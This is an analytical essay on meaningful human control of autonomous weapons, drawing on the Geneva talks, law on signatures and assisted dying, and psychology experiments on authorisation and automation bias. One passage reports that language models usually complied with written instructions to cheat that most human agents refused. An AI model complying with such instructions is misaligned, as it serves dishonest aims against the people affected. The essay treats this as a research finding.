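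A week later, states discussed the report at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

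### The Review Conference and the Trump–Xi understanding

Those negotiations did not follow. The convention's Review Conference met in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

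The Geneva process has so far produced an agreed description of what humans should do, but no new legal duty to do it. States have also not agreed to a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), published on the Red Cross's law blog in December, called for that ban again.

The two largest military powers seemed to go further in the same week. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this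 agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

Even if both presidents meant it, "involved" is a very weak word. It covers someone who presses "approve", someone who could have objected and didn't, and arguably the officer who switched the weapon on last week. An earlier understanding, which the White House published in writing, was more precise about which decision a human has to make. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

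### How close to the attack must the decision be?

A near-time decision to launch each attack would satisfy almost any of these texts. Like Asaro, the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell thinks control always requires such a decision, and the subtitle of her chapter *Banning Autonomous Killing* includes the requirement. They hold this view partly because the facts that make a killing lawful can change quickly. A fighter may drop his rifle, or a family may take shelter beside him. Only someone who considers the situation near the time of the attack can take account of such changes.

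Mark Roorda disagrees in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015). NATO's procedure has six phases: the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, staff work out which weapons would suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the results. An autonomous weapon operates only in the fifth phase. By then, people have decided what the attack is for and estimated the danger to civilians. If they can't expect the weapon to act lawfully in that place, they have to choose another one. Roorda concludes that humans can control the use of an autonomous weapon without making a further decision at the end.

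This shows that much human judgement can go into an attack before anyone launches it. But the procedure developed around crews who also check for themselves. A pilot who arrives over the target and sees a school bus can turn back, and planners may have accepted a risk because they counted on that, so the same plan is less safe without her. The law also depends on someone watching. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

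On the other hand, a last look before the strike adds little when the target is a bunker on an empty island. How close to the strike a human must decide seems to depend on how fast the relevant facts can change. O'Connell's rule is safer where people are the target or live nearby, while Roorda's argument is persuasive for fixed military objects far from civilians.

### Authorising in advance

Some attacks happen too fast for a near-time decision, and some operations last too long for anyone to stay attentive throughout. Devitt proposed in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that people authorise a weapon's actions beforehand in both cases. Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which a patient states what treatment she wants if she later becomes unable to decide. In the military version, an advance control directive, commanders would specify what a weapon may do in which circumstances.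 They could take time to decide, consult lawyers, and record who accepted responsibility for what.

The comparison supports the claim that a decision can still be someone's own long after she made it. But it is misleading in another respect, because a patient's directive concerns her own body, while a commander's concerns people who never agreed to it. The main reason to follow a patient's directive, even if it turns out badly for her, is her right to decide for herself. Nothing similar gives a commander's old decision authority over the people in the target area.

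Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, would have humans do their part even earlier. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she asks whether the aim should be "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. She argues that people under pressure make terrible mistakes, so requiring a person to take the last step may lead to more deaths. She would rather have people certify, through rigorous testing, that a weapon performs the task better than humans do.

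A certificate authorises a type of weapon, much as a regulator approves a drug without deciding whether a particular patient should take it. Someone still has to decide whether to attack a given village that day and authorise the mission. Certification therefore looks more like a necessary addition to a commander's decision than a replacement for it, and the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 already work roughly this way.

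The main objection to all advance authorisation is that circumstances change after a person has consented. A simple model shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians come near a target at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that none has come *t* hours after the commander's decision is then:

P(no civilians yet) = e^(−*t*/10)

This is about 90 per cent after one hour, 55 per cent after six hours, and 9 per cent after a day. If civilians came once a year, a day's delay would hardly matter.

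Defenders can reply that an authorisation should expire before it goes out of date. The limits on time and area in the US directive do this, and those in the December draft would too. Such limits work well when a commander knows roughly how fast things change. She can also attach conditions, but these help only with changes that somebody foresaw and that the weapon can detect. A third reply is that orders to soldiers also go out of date, though a soldier may notice and stop or ask.

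The same difficulty arises in medicine. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in *Enough* (2004) that living wills, a common kind of advance directive, had largely failed, partly because people can't foresee what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. They recommended that patients instead name someone to decide for them when the time comes. The military equivalent would be a person close to the attack with the authority to decide, which is nearly what O'Connell asks for. Devitt's precedent therefore supports advance authorisation less than it seems to, except where no person could decide in time.

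### Is an unused veto an authorisation?

Suppose a weapon shows its operator a target and will fire in fifteen seconds unless she objects. She does nothing, and it fires.

People can agree by staying silent. NATO's members approve many documents by a "silence procedure", under which a draft passes if nobody objects before a deadline. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons describes a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. The members consent by saying nothing. Simmons thinks their silence is consent only if they know that he is asking for their consent, have a definite and reasonable time to object, can object easily, and would not suffer badly for objecting.

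An operator with one target, a clear picture and enough time could meet these conditions, and her silence would then authorise the attack as much as pressing "approve". But if she was looking at another screen, or had twenty targets to consider in a minute, we can't infer from her silence what she decided. The authority for the attack would then come from whoever set the weapon to fire by default. She might still be to blame for not stopping it, just as a commander may be to blame for not stopping her soldiers' crimes even if she didn't order them. Writing about brain–machine interfaces, Steinert and colleagues similarly held that being able to veto a movement does not by itself make it the user's own act.

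An engineer could turn the veto into an approval by making the same weapon hold its fire unless the operator presses a button within fifteen seconds. An attentive operator would have the same control either way, since she can bring about or prevent the attack in both cases. But if she does nothing, perhaps because she is distracted or dead, or because the enemy has jammed the link, only the weapon with the veto fires. Article 36's "positive action" amounts to a rule that weapons should hold fire by default. It is a good rule if wrongly firing is worse than wrongly holding fire, as it usually is when the target might be a civilian, but on a ship under missile attack, holding fire may kill the crew.

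### Fitting the control to the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini conclude that no single standard of control suits every weapon. They give the human three jobs: to stop malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, to be someone who can answer for the attack, and to make sure that a moral agent makes the decision. How much control these jobs require depends on the mission, the surroundings and what the weapon can do. Amoroso and Tamburrini grade that control on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

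| Level | What the software does | What the human does | Her role in the particular attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not choose targets | She selects the target and starts the attack | She performs it |
| 2 | It offers several targets | She chooses which to attack | She selects the target, and may leave the firing to the machine |
| 3 | It selects one target | She approves it before the attack | She authorises it |
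| 4 | It selects a target and prepares to attack | She has a limited time to veto | She supervises it |
| 5 | It selects and attacks | She does nothing after switching it on | None, beyond her earlier authorisation |

Their default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions that allow less control. For example, a veto might be enough for a purely defensive system that shoots down missiles. The default is stricter than Article 36's demand, because approving a single target the software selected would be a positive action but only reaches level 3. Preferring level 2 to level 3 makes sense if choosing among targets forces the operator to compare them, whereas she can approve a single target without much thought.

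This proposal addresses Wood's complaint about missile defences, but diplomats would have to agree on the exceptions and how to describe them. Many weapons could fall under more than one description. A loitering munition may defend a base in the morning and search for targets over a town in the afternoon. The required level of human control would therefore have to depend on how the weapon is used rather than on its model, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

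The Geneva phrase "context-appropriate" also lets control vary with the circumstances, but it sets no default. A state that wanted to send a hunting weapon over a town could decide for itself that the context was appropriate, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule would require it to first persuade other states to accept an exception.

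## Reasons for requiring the act in person

Neither the main texts on autonomous weapons nor the main accounts of control require the person who decides on an attack to fire the weapon herself. There may still be good reasons to require this. Someone who has to act in person can refuse until the last moment, and she probably feels what she is doing more strongly. We may also owe it to the person she kills that a human does the killing. Finally, her act gives everyone else evidence of whose decision it was.

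### The last chance to refuse

Oregon has let terminally ill people obtain a lethal drug since 1997, on condition that they take it themselves, which means a patient can change her mind until she swallows it. By early 2024, according to the state's health authority, 4,274 people had received a prescription and 2,847 of them, about two-thirds, had died from taking the drug. Many of the others died of their illness first, and some may only have wanted the reassurance of having the drug, but some presumably changed their minds.

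Someone who wants humans to do their own killing in war can argue in a similar way:

1. Between a decision to kill and the killing, the facts can change, or the person who decided can come to see them differently.
2. If she has to carry out the killing herself, she can hold back until the moment she acts.
3. A machine holds back only in circumstances that somebody has provided for.
4. So letting a machine carry out the killing gives up a safeguard against a wrong decision.

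The conclusion follows only if the human's part ends well before the machine acts. An operator who has to press "approve" a second before launch can hold back for almost as long as one who has to pull a trigger. A gunner who fires a shell herself can do nothing about it for the next minute. To preserve the last chance to hold back, a weapon has to wait for a late human signal, which can be an approval. The argument therefore supports the near-time decision that Asaro and O'Connell ask for, but not a rule about who fires.

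The argument sometimes relies on a different safeguard, that other people may refuse, as soldiers might when their officer orders a massacre. But this safeguard exists only because one person authorises the act and another performs it, so requiring the officer to do the shooting would remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two people would recognise and refuse a wrongful attack half the time, independently of the other. Together they would stop 75 per cent of such attacks (1 − 0.5²), while one person who both decided and fired would stop 50 per cent. The real gain from involving two people is probably smaller, because the soldier who fires tends to trust the officer who gave the order.

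A person can also refuse without being the one who would have fired. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to use a nuclear torpedo against the American ships harassing it. By the usual account, the launch needed authorisation from Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, and he withheld it. Historians disagree about how close the submarine came to firing.

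### Feeling what one is doing

A separate argument is that a person who only has to approve a killing may be less inclined to refuse than one who has to do it. People hold back from harming others partly because doing it feels terrible. They feel less of this when someone or something else does the harm, so they authorise things they would not do themselves. Anyone who decides to kill ought to feel how serious that is, and the surest way to achieve this is to require her to do the killing herself.

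Psychologists have tested the factual parts of this argument. Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale in the early 1960s and described them in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice of the experimenter and received no shocks. Each version in the table had 40 participants.

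| Where the learner was | Who gave the shocks | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| In the next room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | The participant | 26 |
| In the next room, with his protests audible | The participant | 25 |
| In the same room | The participant | 16 |
| Within reach, so that the participant had to force his hand onto a metal plate | The participant | 12 |
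| In the next room | Someone else, while the participant did another part of the task | 37 |

The last row fits the argument, since nearly everyone carried on when another person pressed the switch, but those participants were helpers and did not authorise the shocks. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann came closer to testing authorisation in Australia in 1974 by having some participants pass on the experimenter's orders and others carry them out. Of those who passed on the orders, 54 per cent went to the end, compared with 28 per cent of those who gave the shocks. But the people who passed on orders had not decided anything either, so their role was more like a radio operator's than a commander's.

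In the other four rows, the participant always performs the act, and the number who went to the end still falls from 26 to 12 as the learner comes closer. Having to perform the act therefore did little to stop people when the victim was out of sight. A drone operator who fires at someone on another continent is in some ways like the participants in the first row, although she can usually see her target. Many of Milgram's participants said afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real, which is a reason for caution about all these numbers. Their doubts may also affect the comparison between rows, if people found the learner more convincing when they sat next to him.

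Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone drops a large man from a footbridge into its path. When the person in the story pushed him by hand, 31 per cent approved, according to Greene's later book *Moral Tribes*, and 33 per cent approved when the person used a pole. When a switch on the bridge opened a trapdoor under the man, 59 per cent approved, and when the switch was somewhere else, 63 per cent did. So touch and distance made little difference. Approval depended on what Greene and colleagues call personal force, which a person uses when the force of her own muscles directly moves the victim. In a second experiment, personal force mattered only when the harm was the means of saving the five, not a side effect.

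This finding gives little support to a rule about firing weapons. Someone who shoots a man uses no personal force, because her muscles only move the trigger. The difference found is between pushing or stabbing and acts done with guns, drones or buttons, so it gives no reason to prefer the operator who fires at a truck to the one who approves the attack. The participants were also judging a story, and people may judge an act harshly but be less reluctant to do it themselves.

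Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2012) measured something closer to resistance in *Simulating Murder*. They asked participants to carry out five pretend attacks, including smashing a rubber hand with a rock, knocking a lifelike baby doll against a table and firing a disabled handgun at the experimenter's face. Other participants watched someone do these things, or made similar movements that did not resemble an attack. Everybody knew that nobody would be hurt. Carrying out the attacks nevertheless constricted participants' blood vessels, a sign of stress, more than watching them or making the similar movements did. Because one of the attacks used a gun, this is better evidence than the footbridge case that people find pulling a trigger aversive in itself. But nobody in the experiment gave an order, so it did not compare carrying out an attack with authorising one.

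In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied people who gave orders. Participants could earn money by having another participant receive a painful shock. Sometimes they delivered the shock themselves, sometimes they commanded someone else to do it, and sometimes they only passed on an order. Brain scans showed less activity in regions associated with empathy when participants commanded the shock than when they delivered it, and the activity was just as low when they passed on an order. In a second study, participants' sense of agency also did not differ between commanding and passing on an order, whether a human or a robot carried out the order.

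This is the most useful result for the choice between performing and authorising because the commanders, unlike the intermediaries, had decided whether the victim would suffer. The commanders therefore had much more control, yet the two groups apparently felt almost equally in control.

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour instead of feelings in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. Participants reported the results of die rolls, and higher numbers earned them more money. About 95 per cent were honest when they did the reporting themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and how many stayed honest depended on how they instructed it:

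- About 75 per cent were honest when they wrote a rule for each number on the die.
- About half were honest when they chose the examples from which the machine would learn.
- Between 12 and 16 per cent were honest when they only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

The participants who set a goal had control, since they could have chosen accuracy and the machine would have reported accurately. They used that control to get the money without writing down a false number. Most of the fall in honesty also occurred among people who delegated, between those who had to spell out what the machine should do and those who could leave it vague. Someone worried by these numbers could require people to perform the act themselves, but could also require whoever gives the order to state exactly what will happen. A commander might have to write down which building the weapon will hit and how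 many civilians she expects to die.

In another part of the research, people gave written instructions to human agents or language models. Most human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models usually complied. This supports the earlier point about the value of a second person who can refuse.

The experiments make it likely that people feel less, and sometimes behave worse, when they don't do a harmful thing themselves. It is less clear whether stronger feelings lead to better decisions about killing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers, partly because fear and anger would not sway them. A soldier who has just lost a friend has strong feelings when she fires, but not all of them restrain her. Showing people the person they may kill, and giving them time to look, seems a more promising way to make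 them take the death seriously than requiring them to do the killing themselves. Milgram's figures suggest that this works, and it can work for someone who approves a killing as well as for someone who fires.

### What we owe the person killed

The arguments so far concern the effects of a rule, but some people think killing by machine would be wrong even if it had only good effects. Sparrow (2016) tries to explain why in *Robots and respect*. He accepts that autonomous weapons might one day attack tanks, ships or aircraft in a limited area more accurately than humans do, but thinks something would still be wrong.

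He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". Even an enemy is someone to whom we stand in a relationship, and killing him is permissible only if it is compatible with that relationship. A soldier who holds fire because a woman is a civilian recognises something about her that gives her a claim against him. Sparrow's argument then runs roughly as follows:

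1. It is wrong to kill people in war without the respect that this relationship demands.
2. The relationship exists only between persons.
3. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, no person decides that its victim should die.
4. So the relationship is missing, and the killing is disrespectful however accurate the weapon is.

Sparrow himself points out that the third step is weak because it treats the machine as the killer. If the machine is only a tool, the officer who authorises its release is the killer, and the relationship can hold between her and the people who die. She may not know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, it isn't yet settled who will die. If people who use these weapons can respect their victims, it is hard to see why she could not.

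Sparrow doesn't find this wholly reassuring. The more its advocates praise a weapon for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it merely passes on its user's intentions. But he suspects that this worry needs a richer idea of autonomy than many planned weapons would satisfy. For those weapons, he appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse is a serious wrong because of what it expresses, even though what counts as mistreating one varies between societies and over time. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people similarly expresses contempt, as if they were vermin, and he takes public hostility to such weapons as evidence that most people see it this way. The victim would die from the same missile if a human had fired it, but he argues that this makes no difference because the officer's weapon is the whole robot.

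In a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves deny that autonomous weapons are really any more disrespectful than weapons armies already accept. Amanda Sharkey (2018) agrees that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity but finds that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

The argument from convention also depends on opinions that may change. People once thought crossbows and submarines dishonourable. If the public got used to autonomous weapons, the argument implies that using them would no longer express contempt, and it would be odd if that were enough to make them acceptable. Public feeling is a reason to avoid giving offence, but governments often have to weigh it against other reasons, such as saving civilians.

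The idea that we owe it to people to do certain things in person has some merit. Armies commonly send an officer to tell a family that a soldier has died, although an email would carry the same information. The visit matters because someone has come and is prepared to face the family. A person who fires a missile from far away faces nobody. Suppose one operator studies a man on video for an hour, worries about whether he is a farmer, and then authorises a machine to fire. Another fires a howitzer at a map reference someone has read out to her. If either treats the victim as a person, it is surely the first. Respect seems to require that a human being consider this man and have a reason for killing him in particular. That rules out a weapon that selects its own targets under a general order, at least when the targets are people, but it doesn't require a human to fire the weapon.

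### Proof of whose decision it was

Nobody can see a decision, and the person who made it may later deny it. If she has to act in person, others can witness the act, and it is difficult for someone else to do it in her name. An order passes through other people, and somebody may forge it, exceed it or claim to have received one she never gave. We can't hold people responsible without establishing what they decided, so there is a case for requiring a personal act wherever the stakes are high. Laws that require a signature seem to follow this reasoning.

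The US Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that once the president has decided to approve a bill, he may direct a subordinate to affix his signature, for instance with an autopen, a machine that reproduces it. The office stressed that he may not delegate the decision itself.

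The lawyers based this on a very old rule. In 1701, an English chief justice held that if a man authorises another to sign a bill of exchange for him, "it is the same as if he had done it himself". For documents under seal, the courts required the agent's authority to be under seal too, unless he signed in the presence of the person he was signing for. A statute of 1677 let someone else sign a will of land only in the presence of the person making it, by that person's express direction and before several witnesses. Requiring better evidence for wills makes sense because nobody can ask the dead what they meant, but the statute required the person's presence rather than his own signature.

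In 1824, Attorney General William Wirt considered the case of a Treasury secretary who was too ill to write. Wirt thought the secretary could use a stamp if he kept it in his possession and either applied it himself or had someone apply it in front of him. Wirt assumed that the secretary could see, so nobody could slip him the wrong paper. He conceded that a stamp is easier to forge than handwriting and that the legislature might ban stamps for that reason, but it had not done so. By 1917, the department no longer required the officer to be present. A farm loan commissioner could have his signature engraved on bonds if the circumstances made it "his own conscious and deliberate act". He had to identify the bonds by number or description and satisfy himself that what they certified was true.

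Blackman (2011), in *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen*, quotes an article arguing that signing a bill outside the president's presence is unconstitutional, whether a machine or a person does it. According to Axios' *What to know about autopen, which Trump claims nullifies Biden pardons* (2025), President Obama became the first president to have an aide sign a law by autopen in 2011. The law was an extension of the Patriot Act.

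The later dispute concerned pardons. On 2 December 2025, President Trump declared void all documents signed by autopen under President Biden, including pardons. Jacobson (2025), in *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons*, explains why legal experts thought this had no effect. The Constitution provides for the president to sign bills, but its pardon clause doesn't mention a signature. Jacobson also cites a federal appeals court, which said in 2024 that the Constitution doesn't restrict the president to granting clemency in writing. The legal historian Frank Bowman told Fortune (2025) that a pardon's validity depends on whether the president intended it. Biden says that he did and that he "made every decision".

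It is clearer who signed Biden's clemency grants than what he decided. The Washington Free Beacon's *Revealed*, which quotes the New York Times, reports that for large groups of prisoners he approved the criteria but not each name. *‘HIGHLY PROBLEMATIC’: DOJ Raised Concerns Over Biden Autopen Clemencies* (Lucas, 2025) describes emails showing that officials in his Justice Department objected at the time to clemency by broad category. In August, *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reported further emails that show officials struggling to interpret and correct grants that the department's pardon attorney had not vetted.

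No court seems to have ruled by late 2026 on whether using an autopen invalidates a pardon. The government has continued to honour at least some clemency documents signed that way. *Repeat offender labeled 'danger to the community' walks free* (Rumpf-Whitten, 2026) describes a prisoner due for release in February, more than two months after Trump's declaration, under a commutation signed by autopen. In March, TribLive carried a report that prosecutors could not make a criminal case over the autopen, while the Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026) quoted officials who said the inquiry was still open.

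A signature in Biden's own hand would not have settled whether he had decided about a particular prisoner, because he could have signed a single page granting clemency to everyone who met his criteria. It is similarly unclear whether a commander who orders a weapon to attack any tank in a valley has decided to attack a particular tank. Firing the weapon herself would show that she launched it, but not what she knew or intended.

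Pulling a trigger is also weaker evidence of who acted than a signature, because anyone can pull a trigger but handwriting differs from person to person. A record of who approved an attack, what they saw and the reasons they gave would usually prove more than the fact that somebody fired. Such records can also be false, and an army that keeps its own has a motive to make them favourable to itself.

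### The final step in assisted dying

Some assisted-dying laws go further than the law on signatures and require the patient to perform the physical act. California's law requires her to "self-administer" the drug, and defines this as an "affirmative, conscious, and physical act". Others may prepare the drug but may not help her ingest it. Under a bill for England and Wales that the House of Commons passed in June 2025, a doctor could prepare a device for the patient and help her use it, but the decision and the final act had to be hers.

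Rules that require a patient to take the lethal drug herself let her refuse until the last moment, provide evidence that she wanted to die, and spare the doctor from killing her. The last purpose has no parallel in war, where requiring a person to perform the act is not meant to protect the weapon.

Other countries pursue the first two purposes without requiring the patient to perform the act. In Canada, a doctor or nurse practitioner gives the injection in almost every case. The law normally requires the clinician to offer the patient a chance to withdraw immediately beforehand and to obtain the patient's express consent. Since 2021, some patients who expect to lose the capacity to consent can waive this step in advance. The ordinary rule requires authorisation close to the time of the act, which gives the patient much the same opportunity to stop as holding the cup would. A critic can reply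 that refusing a doctor who is standing there with a syringe is harder than leaving a bottle in a cupboard. This objection is serious, and requiring patients to perform the act themselves does help reduce the pressure, mainly by letting them choose the time and be alone.

It can also be hard to tell whether a patient is performing an act or authorising it. In 1996, the Australian doctor Philip Nitschke connected a laptop to a syringe. The laptop displayed a series of questions to check that patients understood what would happen, and the machine injected the drug after the last "yes". It is more natural to say that these patients ended their own lives with the machine than that they authorised it to kill them, since the machine decided nothing. The same reasoning suggests that an operator who approves one particular strike carries it out herself, if her weapon is only a tool.

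### People who cannot move

Requiring bodily movement is hardest to defend when someone can't move. Imagine two patients who have the same illness, have made the same decision and have gone through the same checks, but only one of them can lift a cup. The rule gives that patient an option it denies the other, for a reason unrelated to what they want or how well they have thought about it.

Legislatures and courts have differed on whether assisted-dying patients who physically cannot take the drug themselves may have help. In California, doctors and patients argued that disability law entitled patients to help taking the drug if they were losing the use of their hands. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022. He reasoned that such help would change the state's programme by turning a right to end one's own life into a right to have someone else end it. Under a 2017 law in the Australian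 state of Victoria, patients normally had to take the drug themselves, but a doctor could administer it if they were physically unable to.

Italy's Constitutional Court faced the question in 2025, when a woman paralysed by multiple sclerosis asked that a doctor be allowed to give her the lethal drug. The court left the matter undecided because the lower court had not properly established whether she could obtain an infusion pump that she could start with her voice, mouth or eyes. It apparently assumed that starting a pump with her eyes would count as giving herself the drug. That keeps the requirement of a personal act but reduces the movement involved to almost nothing. Accepting a brain signal, as some have proposed for patients who can't even move their eyes, would remove the need for movement.

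Wirt raised the basic objection as early as 1824, when he warned that if officials had to write by hand, the public might lose a good official through "a mere temporary disability in his right hand".

Defenders of a rule for weapons can say that none of this applies to them, since armies already turn away people who can't do the job and nobody has a right to fire missiles. This is a fair defence of a practical rule, chosen because soldiers can all press triggers and inspectors can check that they do, but not of the claim that control itself requires moving one's body. The paralysed woman who starts the pump with her eyes has as much control over whether she dies as a patient who drinks from a cup.

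A signal of another kind can therefore replace bodily movement if it meets four conditions: nothing happens without it, the person gives it late enough to take account of what has changed, she is unlikely to give it by accident, and others can tell that it came from her. Speech, a blink or a breath into a tube can meet these conditions. Accidental signals are a greater problem with brain signals, but repeating the question helps. If a decoder wrongly detects a "yes" once in 20 times, and the errors are independent, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. But the errors are not independent if the person keeps thinking about the act without having decided on it. Spreading the questions over several days and wording some of them so that "yes" means stop would be safer.

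Such a procedure is slow, so it suits a decision to die better than a decision in combat. It would also make the person consider several times what she is doing. Physical movement alone doesn't ensure this, since someone who taps "approve" forty times an hour may never consider what she is doing.

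## When approval is not control

Someone who taps "approve" without considering the proposal has authorised an attack, but it is hard to say that she controls it. Critics of human approval expect this to be the usual case, and their reasons have to do with why armies want targeting software at all:

1. By approving an act, a person controls it only if she would probably have refused a bad proposal.
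2. For that, she has to be able to tell bad proposals from good ones, have time to do so, and be free to say no.
3. Armies want targeting software because it gets through more information, more quickly, than people can.
4. So the better the software does its job, the less the approver will know about each proposal and the less time she will have for it.

If this is right, a rule that a human must authorise every attack produces a record of human approval and little else.

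### Less room for judgement

The political theorist Schwarz develops this argument in most detail in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She builds on Fischer and Ravizza's condition that a person's decisions must be their own, which she takes to require freedom from undue influence and a rough idea of what will follow. Schwarz thinks working with an intelligent weapon makes this condition harder to meet.

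People think slowly and carefully about unusual decisions, and quickly and automatically about routine ones. A fast machine encourages automatic thinking, which tends to skip over doubts and missing evidence. The person approving an attack also knows too little about the machine. If a commander orders her to attack, she usually has some idea of his experience and prejudices, so she can tell when to question him. She has no such knowledge of a neural network, and because engineers keep updating the software, what she learned about it last month may no longer be true. Finally, she has very little time. Some ship defences finish an engagement within seconds, and even a slower system can make its recommendations seem urgent.

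Schwarz also expects people to get worse at making moral decisions when they no longer really make them. She thinks requiring human control is still worthwhile as a legal minimum, but doubts that it can give anyone enough control to make a morally meaningful decision.

Her point about time applies to fewer attacks than it may seem. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an approaching missile, but a building on a target list will usually still be there tomorrow. If an officer has only seconds to consider the building, it is because somebody decided how many targets the officer must review.

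Approvers can also be ignorant when they rely on people rather than machines. A pilot, for example, seldom knows the analysts who picked her target. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while software can keep a detailed record of what it evaluated and rejected. People also sensibly rely on things they don't understand, such as thermometers, that have worked well in similar conditions. But the approver then needs to know how well the machine has performed, and to notice when conditions have changed.

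Filler's main reply is that people also exercise control when they design a weapon, authorise its use and set its limits, and that any gap in accountability results from institutions' choices. This may be true of the commander who sets the limits, but it does not help the officer at the screen, whom the army may still describe as the person who decides.

### Do people follow bad advice?

Schwarz writes that decisions made with such systems are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". Experiments have found a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. They have also found the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement.

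*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had to judge ten times whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often correct, but the pattern suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it more than none or a lot does.

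Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the study's estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

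Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, according to Kahn and colleagues. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes everyone who kept their answer after correct advice. Many of them had probably been right already, so the figure may not show strong distrust. Training may partly explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

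*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree at random, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

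| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

It made almost no difference whether the robot looked like a person or a box with a camera. The participants had some reason to follow its advice. They were unsure of their memory, nobody had told them that the advice was random, and they never learned whether they had been right. But the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and they had no evidence that it was better at the task than they were. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures and that their participants were not experts.

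These participants could take as long as they liked over the final image, so lack of time does not explain why they gave in. They struggled because the symbol had gone and they could check the robot's opinion only against memory. The cadets had only seconds, but they could see the shape of the wing, and they gave in far less often. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that having something to check the advice against can matter more than having a long time to think.

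Reliable automation may make people worse at catching its bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people failed to catch bad advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army that improves its software should therefore expect its approvers to become less careful unless it acts to prevent this.

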